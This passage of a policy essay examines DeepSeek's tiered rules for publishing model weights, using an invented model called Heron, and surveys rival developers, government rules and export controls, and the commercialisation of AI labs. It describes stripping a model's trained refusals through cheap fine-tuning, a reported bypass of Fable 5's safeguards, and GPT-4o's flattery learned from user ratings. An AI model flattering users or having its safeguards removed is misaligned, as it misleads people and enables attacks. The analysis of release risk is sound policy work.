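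| L3 | At least as capable as the best frontier model | Also a sufficient margin of safety, which the company documents internally; otherwise it does not publish the weights |

A red line is the level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The margin of safety is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after the company adds its safeguards.

These levels are a way of estimating marginal risk. An L1 model gives attackers nothing better than what they can already download. An L2 model improves on every available download, though attackers might get as much from a hosted service if they got past its filters. An L3 model would give anyone who downloads it an ability that people could previously get only through a hosted service, and sometimes only after vetting.

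DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), the members come from DeepSeek's management and from its security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee can invite outside experts when necessary. If it finds the risk unacceptable, DeepSeek can postpone the release, publish a different version, or remove the dangerous ability before release.

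### A worked example

Suppose DeepSeek trains a model called Heron. It trails the best closed models by about six months in mathematics, science and ordinary programming, but matches them at finding and exploiting software flaws. The scores below are invented, and each row uses a different test.

| Risk area | Heron | Strongest open-weight model | Best frontier model | Heron's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
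| Cyberattack | 60 | 45 | 60 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological threats | 50 | 55 | 70 | L1 |
| Manipulation | 62 | 60 | 70 | L2 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 48 | 55 | L1 |

DeepSeek classifies each area separately and ignores the overall ranking, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains. Heron's weakness in biology therefore can't offset its strength in hacking. The business magazine Inc. Russia adds that the strictest conditions apply as soon as a model reaches the frontier in any one area. A rule based on general ability would have missed Heron's strength in hacking, since the model looks unremarkable overall, half a year behind the leaders.

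DeepSeek might first consider offering Heron on its own servers. Its testers have the model attack 100 simulated company networks with the service's filters on, and it completes 2 of the attacks. The company decides it can manage this risk by monitoring accounts and blocking abusers, so it offers Heron to the public through its website and API.

Releasing the weights requires a stricter test. Suppose DeepSeek has set its red line at 40 completed attacks out of 100. With the filters off, Heron completes 22, because its training still makes it refuse many of the requests. After cheap fine-tuning to remove those refusals, it completes 36. A skilled attacker then gives it extra practice and better tools, and it completes 44, which is over the line. Whether Heron passes therefore depends on how hard the testers try to make it complete the attacks.

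Testing without service-level safeguards, as TechNode describes it, gives the first of these results. To get the other two, DeepSeek would have to retrain the model as an attacker might, which OpenAI did with gpt-oss. People can remove trained refusals so cheaply that there is a strong reason to do the same for any model at L3.

The committee must also decide whether a margin of 4 is enough. It cannot calculate the answer, because nobody knows exactly how many successful attacks in a simulation correspond to an unacceptable number in the real world. According to the Actualno article, DeepSeek says its red lines are based mainly on the judgement of safety experts and on an international discussion that has only begun.

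If the committee refuses, DeepSeek can keep Heron as a hosted product and train a second version without cybersecurity data. Suppose this version scores 52 on the cyber test instead of 60. That score is below the frontier but above the strongest open-weight model's, so the second version falls to L2. DeepSeek would still need a red-line analysis and the committee's approval, but it would no longer have to document a margin of safety. It might offer the second version to a small group before publishing the weights.

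### What other developers do

In August 2026, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks. The model had scored highly in cybersecurity tests that the company ran itself. Such a short delay helps defenders who already know what to fix, but gives other defenders little time to search for flaws.

GLM-5.3 would have been hard to classify under DeepSeek's rules. By Z.ai's own figures, it beat two leading closed models at finding known flaws, which suggests L3, but it was well behind Claude Mythos 5 at turning flaws into attacks, which suggests L2. Its level would depend on which test is treated as decisive and whether the frontier includes Mythos 5, which only vetted users could get. A Chinese developer can't easily test Mythos 5 and would have to rely on Anthropic's figures.

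In November 2026 Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published a broader framework. A developer using it considers where the model will run, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could cope. The last factor can lead to different decisions about two equally capable models. For example, a developer might accept more help with hacking than with virology because software is quicker to repair, but accept less help with hacking if the likely victims were slow to install patches.

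That approach is a more direct way to assess the harm a release might do than a comparison with other models, but it leaves more to judgement. Two careful assessors could disagree about a society's resilience much more easily than about which of two models scored higher on a test.

Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber abilities, according to the Actualno article, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Users can still run the models privately and adapt them, and developers don't have to withhold the whole model. But defenders also get a weaker tool, and the reduction may be small, as Moonshot's was.

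Meta took another approach in its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, which it wrote while it was still publishing the weights of its best models. Its staff start with catastrophes that a model might help cause through cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons, and work out what someone would need to cause each one. If a model would help significantly without making the catastrophe possible, Meta treats the risk as "high" and limits access to a small research team until it has reduced the risk. If the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, Meta treats the risk as "critical" and stops developing the model. It may release models whose risk is below "high".

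Under these rules, what people could do with Heron would matter much more than how it compares with other models. The comparison would still matter somewhat, because a model does not "uniquely" enable something that people can already do with existing tools.

### Proposals from outside the companies

Özcan and colleagues also propose tiers of release in *Beyond the Binary*. They object that people often treat openness as a goal in itself, even when nobody has shown that a release would be safe. They want developers to base the decision on demonstrated safety and the risk in context, not on ideology or habit. Developers could then share quite capable models under the right conditions, and would withhold or restrict models that pose a credible risk of misuse.

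The word "demonstrated" puts the burden of proof on the developer. DeepSeek accepts that burden most clearly at L3, where it withholds the weights unless it can show a margin of safety. At L1 it presumes instead that a model weaker than those already available for download can be released once it passes the usual assessment. A strict reading of the proposal would require a positive case for safety at L1 too.

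Toh and Jain's Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model would instead let public bodies assign each system to a tier. If a regulator put Heron in the top tier because of its hacking ability, the public would lose the hosted chatbot as well as the download. DeepSeek's two channels avoid this, since a schoolteacher who wants help with a worksheet can use the chatbot without the weights. But a regulator has no product to sell, and that commercial independence is the main thing DeepSeek's committee lacks.

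### The developer judges itself

DeepSeek chooses the tests, sets the red lines, appoints the committee and keeps the record of its reasons, so critics have to rely on its word about whether it found a margin of safety. 刘 doubts that companies will follow rules they wrote themselves when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the frameworks of twelve frontier developers and finds their commitments so vague that outsiders can hardly predict what a company will do, or tell afterwards whether it kept its promises. The median score was about 18%, and a company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every point would score 54%. The low scores may partly reflect how new the field is, since other industries have had decades to develop ways to manage risk.

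DeepSeek could gain by overstating a model's risk, although companies are more often suspected of understating risk so that they can release a model. If DeepSeek withholds its best weights, customers who want that model have to buy access from DeepSeek, whereas anyone with enough hardware can host a published model. Inc. Russia expects that closing the strongest models would make business customers more dependent on the company's own servers. An L3 rating would then give DeepSeek a safety reason for a decision that also makes it money, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether safety or profit was the motive.

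Outsiders can partly check for the first kind of error, because anyone can rerun the tests once the weights are public, as the American testing body CAISI did with GLM-5.2. If DeepSeek published a model as L1 and outsiders showed that it beat every other open-weight model at hacking, the company would have trouble justifying the rating. This would come too late to stop that release, but it gives DeepSeek a reason to be careful about the next one. If a rating leads DeepSeek to withhold a model, outsiders can't check it unless the company gives them access.

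Outside testers could do more if they had access to a model before its weights were published. DeepSeek could offer the model through its API first, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, and switch off the filters for a few independent testers. DeepSeek's policy requires it only to consider this kind of staged release, and only at L2.

A rule may affect decisions inside a company even if outsiders can't enforce it. A security team member who objects to a launch can point to a written condition instead of arguing the case from scratch with colleagues who have a deadline. The policy also makes public what DeepSeek had kept private. Chang and Hsiao report that caution in Beijing encourages Chinese companies to keep information about AI risks confidential, so publishing even a summary is a change.

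### A threshold that moves

DeepSeek compares each new model with its competitors, so a model can move down the levels without being changed. Suppose the company withholds a model called Heron in March. The table shows the cyber scores over the next seven months.

| Month | Heron | Strongest open-weight model | Best frontier model | Heron's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 60 | 45 | 60 | L3 |
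| July | 60 | 55 | 75 | L2 |
| October | 60 | 65 | 80 | L1 |

By October, DeepSeek could publish Heron after an ordinary assessment, even though it is still as good at hacking as it was in March. This makes sense if defenders used the time to repair their systems, or if criminals have already downloaded something better. It makes less sense for an ability that society can't build a defence against in seven months, such as helping an amateur make a biological virus.

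Defenders of a moving threshold can reply that withholding Heron in October would protect hardly anyone and would deprive universities and companies of a useful model. A fixed limit would also require DeepSeek to know in advance at what level of capability a model becomes dangerous, which is harder than finding out whether one model is better than another.

This reply works for a single release, but the small increases in risk add up over a long series. DeepSeek's red lines could limit the total, since the company can keep them fixed while the frontier advances. But the red-line analysis begins only at L2. Once any developer has published a model that crosses a red line, DeepSeek can release models weaker than that one as L1, even if they cross the line too.

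DeepSeek could close this gap by applying the red-line analysis at every level, at least for chemical and biological threats. It would then sometimes withhold a model even though a more dangerous one was already available, and bear a commercial cost for little immediate benefit. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether the more dangerous model stays available and whether other developers would follow DeepSeek's example.

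### When somebody else publishes

Withholding a release has an effect only until a competitor publishes something as good. In the summer of 2026, when GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out in turn, competitors took five or six weeks to do so.

Restraint is most useful at L3, because a model that matches the frontier will usually be well ahead of anything people can download. In the example, withholding Heron in March keeps attackers at 45 instead of 60 until another developer catches up between July and October. Even a few months of delay gives defenders with hosted access an advantage.

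The advantage would last longer if the leading open-weight developers followed similar rules, releasing a dangerous ability only after the frontier had moved beyond it or after showing that the risk was acceptable. Open-weight models would then trail closed ones by design. DeepSeek is not the only developer to hold something back. Z.ai, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent all did so in 2026, but they withheld different things for different lengths of time and followed no common rule.

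One company outside such an arrangement can undo much of it by publishing a model stronger than any already available to download, because the others' withheld models then fall to L1. Developers that withhold their best weights may also lose customers to competitors that still publish theirs. Inc. Russia notes that businesses that must keep confidential data on their own machines could turn from DeepSeek to the open models of Alibaba or Moonshot.

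## What do governments require or forbid?

By December 2026, none of the United States, the European Union or China had banned publishing model weights outright. American federal policy encourages open weights, and the government has intervened mainly on hosted models. The European Union exempts open-source developers from some paperwork unless their models are very powerful. China encouraged publication for years, but in October 2026 it proposed requiring export licences for the weights of its largest and best models.

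| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Whom it covers | Effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order on review before release | Voluntary | Developers of the most advanced models | None that binds |
| US export controls | Binding | Exporters of controlled chips and technology | Published weights fall outside |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same duties as for closed models |
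| EU AI Act | Binding | Anyone who supplies a general-purpose model in the EU | Fewer duties, unless the model poses systemic risk |
| Chinese rules on generative AI services | Binding | Companies that offer such services to the public in China | Cover the service, not the publication of weights |
| Chinese export registration | Binding since 16 October | Exporters of 40 listed technologies | Covers licensing weights abroad; unclear for open publication |
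| Chinese export licences and bans | Draft | The same exporters | Would exempt weights that are already public |

(An operation is one step of arithmetic. Regulators count the operations used in training as a rough guide to how capable a model is.)

### American policy before June 2026

In October 2023, an executive order from President Biden told the Commerce Department to study models whose weights anyone can get. The department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, asked for comments in February 2024. *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (Withers, 2024), written on behalf of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, suggested that rising costs and secrecy might make open-weight models fall further behind closed ones. The AI Security Institute estimates that the gap has instead narrowed in cybersecurity.

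In a July 2024 report, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restricting the weights of the models then available. It advised the government to collect evidence, judge it against agreed indicators, and prepare to act if the risk grew. This advice was not binding. Its main weakness is that officials may notice a danger only after a model is public, when a restriction can affect the next model but not that one.

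The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports open weights. It leaves each developer to decide whether to publish them, but calls for the government to help universities and start-ups get computing power. The plan says open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become standards for businesses and researchers worldwide. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that governments promoting open models have largely ignored the measures needed to reduce the risks.

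Binding American rules on frontier developers have come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers above its threshold to publish information about each new frontier model and report serious safety incidents. The largest developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law makes no exception for open weights, but it doesn't forbid publishing them. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

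In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets the federal government examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before their public release. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that participation is voluntary and that officials had not finished designing the process by late June. In principle, review before release suits open-weight models well, because weights cannot be recalled once they are public. But the strongest open-weight models come from China, and a voluntary American scheme gives their developers no reason to submit them. CAISI, the US testing body, examined the Chinese model GLM-5.2 only after its weights were public.

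### The government and three closed models

Within weeks of signing that order, the administration used much stronger powers against a hosted model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted users on 9 June. On 12 June the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to export either model to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026).

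The phrase "inside or outside" comes from a long-standing rule on "deemed exports". If a company shows controlled technology to a French engineer in California, American law can treat this as an export to France. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) points out that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Applying export law to a hosted model was legally doubtful. The model's weights stay in the data centre, and in earlier guidance the Commerce Department had generally not treated using software over the internet as exporting it. If export law does apply, the government can decide which foreigners may use any American model, even when no technology crosses the border.

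The department was concerned about a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could already do what it unlocked. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the research by Amazon, which provides much of Anthropic's computing. He told reporters that publicly available models, including Chinese ones, also posed every risk he had found. Stamos now works for an AI security company, and his account rests on that one analysis, but it raises a serious objection. If attackers can get the same help from a model they can download, withdrawing Fable 5 adds little protection and mostly inconveniences its customers.

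On 26 June, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers the government had approved. OpenAI said that the model didn't cross the company's own risk threshold, and that the arrangement was temporary and shouldn't become the normal procedure. Hours later, Anthropic announced that the government would let it restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies.

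Fable 5 remained unavailable, although it was the version with stricter safeguards. Officials could know who would use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, which was meant for everyone, though the decision looked backwards to critics. By 6 July the Commerce Department had revoked its order, according to a weekly trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre (2026).

Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, complained to the Associated Press that appointees were choosing who got access to new models company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Companies had no published standard to help them predict the decision. OpenAI's restriction was formally a request, but the company had good reason to comply because it had just seen the government shut down a competitor's models.

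### What export controls can reach

The June order worked immediately because one company controlled all access to the models. Export control depends on someone who holds the controlled item, can refuse to supply it and faces penalties for disobeying. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

Exports of advanced chips are relatively easy to control because very few companies can make them, each chip is a physical object, and a developer needs thousands of them. Smugglers get some through, and a foreign developer can rent chips in a third country, but both are harder than copying a file. Unpublished weights are easier to move than chips, but few people have access to them and the developer has strong commercial reasons to protect them. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that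 required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but exempted published weights. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, there is no longer a single exporter to regulate. American export rules also generally exclude technology and software that anyone can freely obtain, since licensing something already public would achieve little. If a Chinese company publishes a model from China, the United States has no export to control and can only forbid people under its jurisdiction to use the model, which in practice means its own companies. In July 2026 the White House and Congress were considering proposals to ban or severely limit open-weight models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI*.

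Chip controls have constrained Chinese developers but not stopped them. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and no released Chinese model is thought to have reached 10²⁶. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, report that leading Chinese AI founders think their country is about two years behind in computing. Yet most estimates put the best Chinese models only months behind American ones. Better methods and distillation may both have helped keep the capability gap smaller than the computing gap.

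The chip controls may also have encouraged Chinese developers to publish weights. A developer that lacks the chips to serve foreign customers can publish a model's weights and let others run it, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) warns that openness and low prices are spreading Chinese AI so fast that the United States could lose users worldwide even if it keeps its narrow technical lead. On that view, chip controls slow the training of Chinese models but do not stop people from adopting them.

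### The European exemption and where it ends

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It covers all companies, including foreign ones, that supply such a model in the EU, even if they do so by posting it on a public download site. These companies must keep technical documents for regulators, explain the model to businesses that build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data.

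An open-source developer doesn't have to prepare the documents for regulators or the explanation for businesses. It must still meet the copyright and training-data duties, which cover information nobody could learn from the weights. To qualify for the exemption, it has to publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. It doesn't have to release the training data or code.

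The European Commission, which enforces these rules, interprets the licence condition strictly. Its July 2025 guidelines exclude licences that allow only research or require large companies to ask for separate permission. Kimi K3's licence would therefore probably not meet the condition, but the MIT licence of DeepSeek's R1 would.

The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Engineers usually estimate this number as six operations per active parameter per training token. DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, with 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. The largest Chinese models exceed it, at about 2 × 10²⁵. The Commission can also designate a smaller model because of its abilities or number of users, and a developer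 can argue that a larger one does not pose systemic risk.

A developer whose model poses systemic risk must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must then test the model, including by simulated attack, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

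The Act can excuse a developer from some paperwork because publishing a model's weights and design gives outsiders much of the same information. The exemption is limited because publication doesn't make a powerful model less dangerous. According to the Act's preamble, a developer may also find it harder to comply after an open release. An open-weight developer can test its model beforehand and report incidents it hears about, but it can't reduce a newly discovered risk in copies it doesn't control. The Act doesn't forbid publication, and it doesn't specify how much a developer must do before release to make up for this loss of control. Özcan and colleagues say that open-weight models are stretching existing rules to their limits.

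The European Commission's guidelines treat someone who alters a model as a new supplier only if the alteration takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Someone who removes a model's safeguards for a few hundred dollars falls far below that threshold, so the duties stay with the original developer, who can't prevent the removal. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, exempts a model from its security commitments if a more capable one is already available for download. Releasing a more capable open model can therefore end those commitments for weaker closed models. DeepSeek's levels move in a similar way.

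### China's support for openness and control

China has regulated hosted AI more tightly than published weights. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to control what it produces, and services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and registration. These rules apply to a company that runs a published model for the Chinese public, but not to a developer that only publishes the weights.

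In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping called on countries to encourage open source, then said they must ensure AI remains secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, cites the second point as a reason not to read the speech as an unconditional endorsement of open weights, as some listeners did. Chinese law on generative AI also gives development and security equal weight. According to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), Reuters had reported nine days before the speech that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, possibly by barring public release.

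Beijing could have stopped earlier releases, so Webster infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. He doubts that fear of political dissent would lead them to restrict releases. The government already checks the identity of people who go online and monitors the platforms where they could reach a large audience, and the best models need expensive hardware. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is more likely to prompt restrictions. Evidence of such threats has grown since he wrote. According to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

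In August, Cheung and Wang expected Beijing to sort models into tiers. Developers would be free to release basic models, the government would review frontier models before release, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. The October proposal is close to this.

### The Chinese draft on exports

On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. Of the 23 that concern AI, six would be banned from export and 17 would need a licence, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*. The bans would cover tools that write and disguise malicious code for attacks on critical systems, and models trained on what China classes as "core data". Exporting technology for finding software flaws, which defenders also need, would require a licence above certain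 thresholds.

A frontier model's weights, source code and training methods would need a licence if the model reached 10²⁶ operations in training, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten. The parameter threshold would cover models such as Kimi K3 that a threshold on operations alone would miss. Like many Chinese models, K3 has a "mixture of experts" design, with only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters active. By the usual estimate, it would reach 10²⁶ operations only after about 160 trillion tokens of training, compared with about 6 trillion for a model of the same size that used every parameter.

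ChinaTalk notes that a developer could avoid the size limit by building a model slightly below it. The top-ten test is harder to avoid but much vaguer. The draft does not say who would rank the models. It mentions performance, safety, training efficiency and number of uses, so a popular but mediocre model might qualify.

What happens to a listed model also depends on how the developer supplies it abroad:

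| Form of supply | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website, app or subscription software | Generally outside the controls |
| The developer's own servers in another country | An export, possibly with an automatic licence |
| A foreign company's servers | An export that needs a licence |
| Weights licensed to a foreign customer | An export that needs a licence |
| New weights published for anyone | Unclear, though open-source work could get automatic licences |
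| Weights already public | Outside the controls |

The ministry said it would allow exports for open-source development once the developer had registered, according to *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* in the state newspaper Global Times. Developers can keep publishing if officials approve every registration, and the government mainly gains a record of who releases what. But if officials can refuse, developers would need the government's permission to publish. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption for public weights also gives developers a reason to release large models before the rules take effect.

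Registration is already compulsory for exports of the 40 technologies, including exports that were under way on 16 October. It applies when a company sells a technology abroad, licenses it for foreign use or comes under foreign control. The ministry can add other cases. Jincheng Tongda & Neal gives the licensing of model weights as an example. The form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases. On 20 November, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) still described both the list of technologies and the activities requiring registration as unsettled.

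The consultation closed on 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the rules as a proposal. Developers have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba presented its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights and that Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before release. They link these steps to the proposal, but the companies had other reasons too. Tencent's chief AI scientist said models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do real harm. Alibaba may also earn more from a model that customers can't download.

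### Proposals for American open models

Many American proposals are designed to compete with Chinese releases, on the premise that the United States can't stop them. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would direct the Commerce Department to support the use of American open models and identify what hinders them. Its sponsor introduced it on 27 August, and a House subcommittee approved it on 1 September, according to the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans' *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026). PolicySoup's bill tracker, *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026), lists it as still in committee.

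Leading AI developers are wary of coordinating with each other, even against theft and distillation, because agreements between competitors can be illegal under competition law. They have asked Congress for a "safe harbor" that would protect such cooperation. In *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes granting it only to developers that promise to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation.

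A schedule would help businesses, which can't plan around the occasional releases American companies make now. Developers would get something in return for publishing. Letting the largest companies cooperate would give the public more competition in exchange. The evaluation would also give independent testers a say before publication, which neither DeepSeek's policy nor the voluntary American review guarantees.

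Suitable models are hard to find. The institute says that each must be strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and of little use to competitors who want to copy its developer's best work. It believes such models exist but accepts that the range is narrow. The range may also disappear, because a model that beats GLM-5.3 in general ability will probably be good at hacking too, unless its developer can remove that skill. Attempts to do so have had limited success. If the evaluators then reject the model, the developer either misses its schedule or publishes something that few people want.

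Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, proposes paying developers instead. The government would set performance and safety standards and promise tens of billions of dollars to American companies, paid only when they deliver open models that meet those standards. Hedlin also wants federal agencies to prefer American open models when they need to customise a model or run it themselves, and he wants closed developers to sell the right to distil their models. He argues that the United States and China could agree on safety rules more easily if both published frontier models, because each would be limiting itself. His plan would cost much more than the institute's, but it doesn't require Congress to relax competition law.

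### Countries that depend on foreign models

Most countries produce few frontier models and must rely on American or Chinese companies for them. In February, CNAS (2026) wrote that many governments were developing their own AI partly in case Washington restricted access or used their dependence as leverage. Four months later, the Commerce Department's order cut off every foreign user of Fable 5. The Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* argues that open weights protect against such a cutoff.

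Many national AI projects depend on open weights. An index described in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* tracks 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty of them develop language models, and 40 of those disclose how they built them. Seventeen started from scratch, 19 adapted an existing open-weight model, and four did both, so 23 of the 40 rely at least partly on weights that someone else published.

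The strongest open weights are Chinese. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns Europeans that adopting them uncritically would replace one dependency with another. Lawfare compares this risk with the telephone networks that Chinese companies built abroad two decades ago. Ethiopia could no longer do without its network, and it needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain a strong position. The comparison is imperfect because a country can copy and alter a model's weights without the supplier's help, which it could not do with telephone equipment.

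The Chinese draft that appeared in October would generally leave foreigners free to use Chinese models through an API but make it harder to obtain the weights of the best ones. When it appeared, Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS asked in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* what a Chinese retreat from open weights would mean for countries that want control over their own AI. In *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, Shivam (2026) expects Indian companies to face uncertainty over future releases and commercial use. A company that wants a chatbot might hardly notice the change, but a government that chose Chinese models so that nobody could cut it off would again depend on a foreign supplier for access.

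A country that has already downloaded Kimi K3 will still need newer weights within a year or so to stay near the frontier, and it will probably run them on chips that need an American export licence.

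## How does offering products to the public change an AI organisation?

A developer that sells its models gets money and information that a research laboratory lacks, and takes on obligations to customers, suppliers and investors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind began as research organisations and now build models largely for sale. It is hard to tell whether selling models has made them less careful, because over the same years their models became more powerful and they faced more competitors.

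### How a product helps build the next model

A developer pays to train a model before it can sell anything. If the model attracts customers, their payments cover the cost of running it and help pay for the next one. Sales also lead investors to put in far more than the company has earned. The developer spends much of that money on computing power, trains a better model and sells it to more people.

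OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had grown from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025. Its computing capacity also grew about tenfold over the same period, from 0.2 to about 1.9 gigawatts. The figures don't show which caused which, since a company also needs more computers to serve more customers.

A product also shows the developer where its model fails. If a programmer rejects a model's first attempt to fix some code and accepts the second, which passes the tests, the developer gets a realistic task with a bad answer and a good one. It can then train the next model to prefer the good one. Companies usually promise business customers not to train on their data, so individuals supply much of this material. In 2025 Anthropic changed its terms so it could train on consumers' conversations unless they opted out.

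User feedback can also make a model worse. OpenAI traced GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 partly to a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so the signal rewarded agreement.

The benefit of usage data is less well documented than that of revenue. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 before it had many users, which suggests that a developer can get close to the frontier without a popular product. However, American companies allege that Chinese developers took a shortcut by distilling American models.

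Offering products to the public gives customers influence over what a developer builds. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that Anthropic described individual customers to investors as a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", because although they pay little, people who like Claude at home ask for it at work. Free users cost money to serve, and in early 2026 OpenAI began showing some of them advertisements, less than two years after Altman called advertising a last resort.

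### Obligations to customers and governments

An AI organisation that offers products to the public has more continuing obligations than one that only publishes papers. It has to keep its service running, answer complaints, look for abuse, and protect its users' data and its own model weights. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warned investors about hackers working for governments and about people who might take jobs at the company under false identities. It also doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

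Some of these obligations conflict. A developer that wants to detect misuse must keep records of conversations, which many business customers don't allow. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the company's share prospectus, lists Fable's data-retention problems among the reasons Anthropic struggled against its competitors in the third quarter of 2026. Correcting a fault after release is also expensive. Anthropic told investors that it might have to withdraw or retrain a model already in use, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows that some customers will fight to keep a model they like.

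Governments are both large customers and regulators. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describes how Anthropic fell out with the American military by refusing to let it use Claude for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The company warned investors that other customers might delay or cancel purchases whatever the outcome.

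### OpenAI, from charity to company

OpenAI began as a non-profit, and its donors eventually gave it about $130 million of the $1 billion they had pledged. Musk puts his share at $38 million, according to NewsX's *Elon Musk Loses OpenAI Trial To Sam Altman*. OpenAI expected to need billions for computing.

In March 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company controlled by the non-profit. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and the non-profit would get anything above that. Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, so the cap would matter only if OpenAI became enormously valuable. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

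ChatGPT made such a valuation plausible. OpenAI launched it on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview", and a million people signed up within five days. In January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest a reported $10 billion more.

The board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Altman in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and investors lobbied for Altman's return. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. Many employees had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. Money may have influenced them, but the board had also barely explained its decision, and many of them admired Altman. The episode shows that a board with the legal power to dismiss a chief executive may be unable to use it when staff and investors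 can take the business elsewhere.

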